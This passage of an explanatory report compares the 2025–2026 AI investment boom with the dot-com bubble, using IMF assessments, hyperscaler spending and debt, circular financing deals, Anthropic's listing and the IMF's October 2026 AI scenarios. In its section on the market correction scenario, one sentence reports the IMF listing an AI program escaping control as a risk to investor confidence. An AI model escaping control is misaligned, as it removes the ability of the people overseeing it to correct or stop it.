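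Much of the argument was about which measure to use. The Bank of England reported that share valuations were close to their dot-com peak on CAPE but further below it on the forward price-earnings ratio. Losses from a crash looked several times larger than in 2000 in dollars, but only moderately larger relative to GDP. Estimates of AI borrowing in 2025 ranged from about $100 billion to more than $600 billion, depending on which borrowers and debts were included. More data would not settle these differences or whether the boom was a bubble, because people were using different measures and different definitions of "bubble".

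Other disagreements were about facts that nobody yet knew:

| Question | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| Would AI companies earn the profits that analysts forecast? | Several more years of results |
| How long would AI chips stay useful? | Rental prices and write-offs once supply caught up with demand |
| How much would households cut their spending after a crash? | Better data on who owns shares and how they respond to losses |
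| Who would bear the losses on AI debt? | Accounts from private companies and the funds that lent to them |

The choice between CAPE and the forward ratio also depends on the first of these questions. If the profits of 2025 would last, CAPE overstated how expensive shares were. If those profits depended on an investment surge that would end, the forward ratio made shares look far cheaper than they were. Grantham and Oppenheimer could therefore accept the same data on prices and past earnings but reach opposite conclusions, because they expected different future profits.

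## Spending, debt and the IMF's new scenarios from February to December 2026

Financing changed more during 2026 than any other difference Gourinchas saw in January between the AI and dot-com booms. The largest companies began planning to spend about as much on capital investment as they took in from their operations, and circular deals came to rely more on debt than on shares. Earnings held up. In October the IMF published a more severe AI bust scenario than the one Gourinchas had used in January. The year's figures are harder to interpret because war broke out in the Middle East on February 28 and raised energy prices, inflation and interest rates.

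### Capital expenditure catches up with cash flow

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). They planned to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) gives about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. Meta's upper figure was twice what it spent in 2025.

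The planned increase of about $330 billion equals about 1% of US GDP. In the dot-com boom, IT investment took five years to rise by 1.1% of GDP. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the hyperscalers' totals include buildings and spending abroad. Even so, by October 2026 it was much harder to defend Gourinchas's remark of a year earlier that the United States was "not yet at the levels of the surge investment" of the dot-com boom.

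Cash flow did not grow as fast as investment. The five largest hyperscalers, including Oracle, took in $603 billion from their operations in 2025. If that sum grew by 18.7%, its recent yearly average, it would reach about $716 billion in 2026, slightly less than the top of the other four companies' combined spending plans, which exclude Oracle. Gourinchas's warning that planned investment would "vastly exceed" cash flow was too strong for the group, but he was right that investment was rising relative to cash flow.

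By late October the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Meta's operating cash flow, which was $115.8 billion in 2025, would have had to grow by 25% to cover $145 billion of spending. Meta had $81.6 billion in cash and securities, so a shortfall of $10 billion or $20 billion would not have endangered it. But the company could no longer pay for its data centers, dividends and acquisitions out of current income, as it had in 2025.

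Companies can cut planned spending in a bad year more easily than they can get out of a signed lease. The $3 trillion in The Next Web's title is Bloomberg's count of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had already committed to spend in future years. It covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items. The total is about five times the companies' 2025 operating cash flow. Much of it is affordable when spread over decades, but the companies would owe it even if demand for AI grew less than they expected.

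The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that the United States would spend more than $10 trillion on data centers and related infrastructure in the seven years to 2032, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal story. Most of that money had yet to be spent. It would average about 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than the country spent on its railways, its power grid or the internet. Kedrosky put telecommunications spending at 1% of GDP at the peak of the telecom boom.

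The large hyperscalers had entered this cycle with plenty of cash, as Atsi Sheth, the chief credit officer of the rating agency Moody's, pointed out and 凤凰网 also reports. Because companies like Google and Microsoft held so much, some people thought the worry about debt was misplaced, and nobody expected Alphabet, Google's parent, to default. But Alphabet was one of the two companies whose free cash flow had since turned negative.

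### More debt than equity in the circular deals

In January the IMF was worried about circular deals but gave no total for them. It gave one in its October Global Financial Stability Report, whose findings Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) summarize in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. IMF staff reviewed 14 circular deals since 2023 and found about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments.

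The mix of debt and equity matters more than the total. Nvidia had bought shares in OpenAI, but debt made up more than two thirds of the money in the 14 deals the IMF looked at. That makes them look more like Lucent's lending to its customers in 2000. The totals don't show who lent the $650 billion. If suppliers lent it, they could lose both their sales and their loans, as Lucent did, while losses on loans from banks and funds would spread outside the AI industry.

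An invented deal at one hundredth of the IMF's totals shows how the damage would build up:

1. An AI developer receives $3 billion for new shares and borrows $6.5 billion. In return it promises to buy $14 billion of computing over several years.
2. Its supplier counts on the $14 billion when it forecasts revenue, and its own shareholders and lenders rely on the forecast.
3. The developer's sales disappoint, and it can pay for only half of the computing.
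4. The supplier cuts its revenue forecast by $7 billion. The developer's shares lose value, and so do the loans to it, because the same weak sales were supposed to repay them.

Each of these losses would be bearable alone, but they have the same cause and would occur together. Vamvakidis and Wu describe the same chain in general terms, adding that hyperscalers were borrowing more and that investors were borrowing to buy AI shares. The investors' borrowing is the kind of hidden leverage that brought down Archegos in 2021.

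In January Gourinchas and Adrian had asked for strict lending standards at banks exposed to technology. In October the IMF wanted regulators to consider more specific measures, including capital requirements and limits on concentration for banks' exposures to AI and private credit. A capital requirement makes a bank fund more of a loan with its shareholders' money. If a bank must hold $12 of its own capital against every $100 lent to data centers, up from $8, it can absorb 50% more losses before its depositors or creditors are at risk.

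In the IMF's yearly stress test, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would fall below their required capital in a severe hypothetical recession, up from 18% a year earlier. The result doesn't isolate the effect of AI. But those banks' links with funds and other non-banks were deepening, so losses on a private credit fund's AI loans could reach them indirectly.

### The market falls of October

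Investors became nervous in the week of October 12, as finance ministers and central bankers gathered in Bangkok for the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank. On October 13, investors sold off AI-related shares across Asia. South Korea's Kospi index fell as much as 7% before closing down 5.5%, according to the Associated Press' *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). Bonds issued by data center companies such as CoreWeave also fell that week, and two Australian data center companies suspended plans to list their shares, citing volatile markets.

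South Korea was vulnerable to such a fall. Its stock market had been unusually concentrated in a few companies, even by its own standards, and its exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year before, largely because of AI. Because the country gains so much from selling chips, it would lose a great deal if the orders stopped. But the falls that week did not amount to a crash, and they did not prevent the largest share sale in history five weeks later.

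According to 凤凰网, investors sold because they were worried about whether AI developers could make a profit and about the cost of borrowing. Only the first worry is specific to AI. Vamvakidis and Wu attribute the rise in government bond yields to inflation from higher energy prices, concern about public finances and, in some countries, stronger growth than expected. The war was therefore pushing down AI shares through its effect on energy prices and interest rates.

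The dividend formula shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a share will pay $3 next year, investors demand a return of 9%, and they expect the dividend to grow by 3% a year. The share is worth $3 / (0.09 − 0.03) = $50. If higher bond yields raise the required return to 9.5%, the share is worth about $46, a fall of 8%. If investors instead expect growth of 5%, as they might from a technology company, the same rise in the required return takes the share from $75 to about $67, a fall of 11%. Expected dividends do not change in either case. Shares whose value depends on distant profits lose more when interest rates rise, and AI shares are an extreme example.

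### Anthropic's results and stock market listing

Anthropic gave the clearest evidence on whether AI developers could earn money, because it had to publish accounts before it listed. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It made an operating profit in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that holders can exchange for shares.

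In 2025 Anthropic had expected to spend about $1.70 in cash for each dollar of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 its operating costs were about $1.03 per dollar of revenue. Cash spending and accounting costs are different measures, so the comparison is inexact, but the improvement is large. Anthropic had not expected to break even until 2028. On this evidence, Powell's description of the dot-com businesses of the 1990s as "ideas rather than companies" did not fit Anthropic, whose accounts were now public.

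The same filing also contained reasons for caution. Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and neither rate could last. Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI's commitments at the end of 2025 were about $1.15 trillion, almost 90 times its revenue for that year. Anthropic's commitments were much more believable by comparison, but meeting them still depended on the company becoming several times larger.

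Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 19, for about $81 billion. The price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Within a week the shares had dropped below $83, as Terrats (2026) reported in Fortune, and by December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price. Such large moves in about two weeks, with no new results to explain them, show that investors disagree about what the company is worth.

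Whether the first-day price was a dot-com price depends on which sales one divides by.

| | Price-to-sales ratio at the first market price |
|---|---|
| Median technology listing, 1999 | 43.0 |
| Median technology listing, 2000 | 49.5 |
| Median technology listing, 2025 | 13.7 |
| Anthropic, sales of the previous four quarters | 46 to 50 |
| Anthropic, latest quarter's sales times four | 26 |

Ritter's medians use sales over the previous twelve months. Anthropic's twelve-month sales can be calculated from its growth rates, except for the last quarter of 2025, which is why the figure is a range. By that measure, investors valued Anthropic like a typical internet company at the dot-com peak. But its sales had grown twelvefold in a year, so the older quarters are a poor guide to its size in November, and the ratio of 26 is fairer. Either figure is well above the 2025 median.

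The listing was also large relative to the economy. Anthropic's first-day value was more than 5% of US GDP, while all 631 technology companies that listed in 1999 and 2000 together came to somewhat less than 10%.

In January Gourinchas and Adrian had worried about unlisted AI companies that were borrowing. Anthropic's listing partly eased that concern, because lenders could now read its accounts. It also spread the risk to ordinary shareholders, who had previously owned Anthropic only indirectly, through companies such as Amazon and Alphabet. Those companies' profits could become more volatile. A company that owned 10% of Anthropic and recorded the stake at its market price would gain or lose about $17.5 billion with every 10% move in the shares. For comparison, Amazon's net income in 2025 was $77.7 billion.

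Profits at established companies continued to support share prices. Vamvakidis and Wu describe "exceptional earnings growth" at the companies driving the boom. Gourinchas had based his January judgment partly on robust earnings, and that part therefore held up for most of the year. However, an investment boom also inflates its suppliers' profits while the spending lasts.

### What the war did to the forecasts and what AI did

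The IMF's forecast for world growth in 2026 barely moved between April and October, as two large forces pushed it in opposite directions. *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026), the first chapter of the IMF's April *World Economic Outlook*, gives the April figures, and the *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) gives the July figures. The war closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade.

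| Forecast | World growth in 2026 | World growth in 2027 | Assumption about the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 3.3% | 3.2% | No war |
| April 2026 | 3.1% | 3.2% | Disruption fades by mid-2026 |
| July 2026 | 3.0% | 3.4% | Strait starts to reopen in mid-July; prewar conditions by March 2027 |
| October 2026 | 3.1% | 3.4% | Strait reopens in March 2027; broadly prewar conditions by October 2027 |

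The News' *IMF edges 2026 global growth forecast lower to 3pc* gives the July assumption, and Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) gives the October one.

AI investment only partly explains the result, though news reports in October generally said that it had offset the energy shock. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) is one example. The IMF estimated that closing the strait would have cut world growth in 2026 by 0.9 percentage points if nobody had adapted, according to Xinhua. Gulf producers rerouted their oil, other countries produced more, companies drew down their stocks, and the world economy needed less oil per unit of output than it once had. These changes, which had nothing to do with AI, reduced the loss by two thirds, to about 0.3 points.

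Adding the remaining 0.3 points back to the October forecast gives 3.4%. The April chapter shows that IMF staff had been about to forecast the same figure before the war began. If AI had boosted world growth in 2026 by much more than the IMF expected in February, the sum should be higher. The figures are rounded and other things changed too, so the calculation isn't conclusive. But it suggests that the forecast already included strong AI investment, and that this investment kept growth from falling further but didn't add much more than expected.

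The change in the IMF's forecast between July and October is better evidence that AI supported growth. The IMF pushed back its assumed reopening of the strait by about eight months, which should have lowered the growth forecast. Instead the forecast rose by 0.1 points, and Lawder attributes the improvement largely to AI infrastructure. The October WEO assumed an average oil price of $95.74 a barrel for 2026. In April, IMF staff had assumed $82, and about $100 in an "adverse scenario" in which the war dragged on. The October oil price assumption was thus close to the adverse scenario's, while forecast growth stayed at the level of the milder April forecast.

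The IMF's forecasts also varied widely by country. It expected South Korea's economy to grow by 3.3% in 2026 on foreign demand for its chips, according to 后 (2026), in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, a summary in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. It expected Saudi Arabia's to shrink by 3.3%. The IMF lowered its forecasts for about 47% of economies, and 32 countries accounted for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. Poorer countries that import energy and sell no AI hardware did worst, with no offsetting gain from the AI boom.

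The US growth forecast for 2026 was 2.3%, almost unchanged from 2.4% in January. The war hurt the United States less than it hurt Europe because the United States exports more energy than it imports. AI spending also helped, but less than its size would suggest. Technology spending grew strongly in the last quarter of 2025 but added little to US output because companies imported so much of the equipment. IMF staff illustrated this in April with a scenario in which a further AI surge raised US investment by 2% to 4% over two years. In that scenario, US GDP was only 0.2% higher in the first year, while output in emerging Asia rose by 0.3% to 0.4%.

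In April the IMF raised its estimate of the probability of a US recession in 2026 from 30% to 35%, mostly because of the war rather than AI. Staff gave extra weight to the oil shocks of the 1970s in the new estimate. They also raised the growth threshold for a recession from 0.8% to 1%, which by itself increases the probability.

### How the IMF's assessment moved from April to October

The AI boom came first in the IMF's list of risks in January. In April the war replaced it, and a "reevaluation of productivity gains from new technology" came second. Staff noted that the shares of some technology companies had already fallen and that a wider correction would add to those losses. By July the IMF judged the risks to the world economy more balanced than in April, but still included a repricing in financial markets among them. In October the WEO again put the war and energy prices ahead of AI,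 but the Global Financial Stability Report listed an AI-driven correction first among three main threats to markets, followed by government bond yields and cyberattacks. According to 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026), the IMF counted high valuations and growing debts at AI companies among the reasons financial risks were elevated.

Gourinchas was no longer responsible for the October assessment. The IMF had expected his successor, Tenreyro, to join on August 10, and according to the Associated Press, Tenreyro was presenting the WEO in Bangkok as director of research by October 13. That day, a photo caption in The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026) still called Gourinchas the chief economist, so readers relying on it would wrongly credit him with scenarios published under Tenreyro.

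The IMF does not seem to have updated its January estimate that potential overvaluation was about half that of the dot-com episode. A similar phrase in the April WEO is easy to mistake for an update. In a scenario called "AI Disappoints, Risk Off Ensues", staff assumed that US share prices would fall by 20%, which they put at "about half the size" of the fall that ended the dot-com boom. This was an assumption about how far prices might fall, not a new estimate of how far they stood above the level implied by a model.

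On the January estimate, a return to fair value would probably have meant a fall of only 9%, so a 20% fall assumes that fair value drops as well. A 20% fall is also about two fifths of the S&P 500's 49% fall after March 2000. "About half" describes the loss of wealth better, since a 20% fall from January's level would have wiped out share value equal to about 45% of GDP, compared with a little under 90% after the dot-com peak.

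The April scenario was considerably harsher than the October 2025 one behind Gourinchas's 0.4%.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share prices | "Modest decline" | −20% | −20% |
| Extra interest paid by companies | +0.5 points in advanced economies | +0.75 points in the United States, +0.5 in other advanced economies | Marked tightening of financial conditions |
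| Collapse in AI investment | No | Yes, with total investment down 3% | Yes |

In April staff assumed that the fall in investment would be concentrated in the United States and would undo the recent rise in technology spending. Total investment is about a fifth of US GDP, so a 3% fall would be about 0.6% of GDP. That is larger than the net rise in IT investment's share of GDP from 2022 to 2025, which makes sense if AI spending had displaced other technology purchases. Staff also assumed that shares outside the United States would fall by 15%, that government borrowing costs would rise, and that investors would sell dollars. The dollar often strengthens in a crisis, as it did slightly when the war began, but in this case the trouble would start with American assets.

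### The three AI scenarios of October

In October, IMF staff modeled three ways the AI boom could develop. Deniz Igan, who heads the IMF research department's work on the world economy, discussed them in *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管*, an interview with 葛 (2026) for Yicai. The IMF stressed that the bust scenario was not a forecast and did not say which of the three was most likely.

| | Strong returns | Capacity bottlenecks | Market correction |
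|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | Companies adopt AI faster, and productivity rises by 0.8% in ten years | Demand stays strong, but Asian suppliers of hardware can't keep up | AI's productivity gains don't arrive on time, and US shares fall by 20% |
| World GDP compared with the baseline | 0.6% higher by 2029, almost 1% in the long run | 0.2% higher by 2029 | 1.1% lower by 2028 |
| Other effects | Little extra inflation | US inflation 0.4 points higher by 2028; Federal Reserve's rate about 0.7 points higher | US GDP 1.8% lower; GDP of Asian economies in the AI supply chain 1.7% lower |

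The gain under strong returns looks small beside the loss in the correction, partly because staff were cautious about the gain. They used the same figure as a year earlier, a 0.8% rise in productivity over ten years, which they had then described as near the bottom of existing estimates. The faster timing is new, with two thirds of the gain arriving in the first five years. The table therefore does not show that AI's potential harm to the world economy is greater than its potential benefit.

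The bottleneck scenario estimates the effects of what Gourinchas had worried about most in October 2025. Companies keep spending as much on AI but get less for it because chips and other equipment become more expensive, and the productivity gains come later. In the meantime, Americans pay more for imports and the Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 0.7 percentage points, two fifths of the 1.75 points by which it raised them in 1999 and 2000.

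There were early signs of such a bottleneck. According to 后, memory chip prices were rising fast enough to show up in the core goods prices of some advanced economies. Igan's interviewer noted that the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve had also begun to raise rates. In April, the IMF had still expected the Federal Reserve to keep cutting them. The change can't be attributed to AI alone, because the war had raised energy prices. Igan said higher rates are most needed where both forces push up prices, energy by making supply scarcer and AI by adding to demand. The United States was one such country.

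According to 凤凰网, investors in the market correction scenario lose confidence either because AI falls short of expectations or because AI companies earn far less than expected. Earnings could disappoint even if the technology worked, as Gopinath had suggested at Davos. The IMF added that confidence could also collapse if a complex AI program escaped control or if someone used AI for a devastating cyberattack, risks that had no equivalent in the dot-com boom.

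The losses would then spread through household wealth, investment and Asian exports, much as Gourinchas and Adrian had described in January. Igan added that the stress could move from shares into government bonds, which would raise borrowing costs even in countries that had gained nothing from AI.

A 1.8% loss of US output is plausible for a shock of this size. A 20% fall in shares would reduce US spending by between 0.3% and 1.3% of GDP a year, depending on how strongly households respond. Lower investment and more expensive credit would have to account for the rest. If households cut spending by only 1 cent for each dollar of lost wealth, those other effects would have to account for most of the lost output, and part of the fall in investment would reduce imports instead of US output. The IMF's figure therefore fits better with the middle or upper part of the range of household responses.

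### Why the loss of 1.3 points can't be set beside the earlier 0.4%

A different figure received the most attention. 凤凰网, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a bust could lower world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. This is about three times Gourinchas's 0.4%, but the difference does not show that the IMF thought an AI bust was three times as dangerous as before.

The 0.4% loss came from a much milder shock that did not include the 20% fall in share prices or the drop in AI investment that staff assumed in October 2026. A larger assumed shock produces a larger loss even if the economy is no more vulnerable than before.

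The dates and baselines also differ. The 0.4% figure is for 2026, the first year of the older scenario, and is relative to a forecast made before the war and the surge in spending plans. The 1.3-point figure is for 2028, when two more years of the boom would have left more data centers, more debt and more exports to lose.

Finally, a loss in the level of output differs from a loss of growth in one year. The two are equal in the first year of a shock, so the distinction did not matter for the 0.4%, but it does for 2028. Suppose world GDP is 100 in 2026 and, without the shock, would grow by 3.4% in 2027 and 3.1% in 2028, reaching 106.6. A level 1.1% below that is about 105.4. If all of the loss came in 2028, growth that year would be about 2.0%. If it built up evenly, growth would be only about half a point lower in each of the two years.

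The two October figures seem inconsistent. If output were on its baseline until 2028 and growth that year were 1.3 points lower, GDP would end up about 1.3% below the baseline, not 1.1%. Both figures can be right if the world economy starts 2028 about 0.2% above the baseline, for instance because the boom is stronger before it ends. "Up to" may also refer to the worst variant of the scenario. The 1.1% figure is the better one to cite because Igan gave it herself and it is clear what it measures.

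For the same 20% fall in US shares, the size of the loss depends mainly on how much investment and credit shrink with it, and the IMF had included both since April. The main change between October 2025 and October 2026 was therefore in how severe a bust IMF staff thought worth modeling. In October 2025 they mentioned a severe AI crash as a possibility, and a year later they gave a full set of figures for it.

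### Warsh, Georgieva and the room to respond

American officials were more hopeful than the IMF. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, described AI in October as perhaps the most consequential change to the US and world economies in his lifetime. He expected some turbulence at first but argued that in the long run AI would let the economy produce more without necessarily raising inflation. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, stressed that the transition could be disruptive.

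The IMF's Georgieva argued that people tend to expect too much of a new technology at first and too little later, and that in October 2026 they were expecting too much. If productivity did not rise soon, she argued, disappointed investors might pull out, and the IMF would have to deal with the consequences. She did not dispute the long-run gains, so her argument and Warsh's can both be true. The dot-com boom is the obvious precedent, since the internet changed the economy but most people who bought technology shares in March 2000 still lost money.

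Governments and central banks would have had less room to respond than in January. In April the IMF expected US core inflation to return to 2% during 2027. In October it expected this only by the middle of 2028, according to Xinhua. A central bank that is raising rates to fight inflation could still cut them if shares crashed, and a crash would itself reduce inflation. But the bank would be slower to cut if energy prices were still rising. Government debt and the cost of servicing it were also higher. Vamvakidis and Wu write that policymakers had "much less room to support the economy following shocks than in the past".
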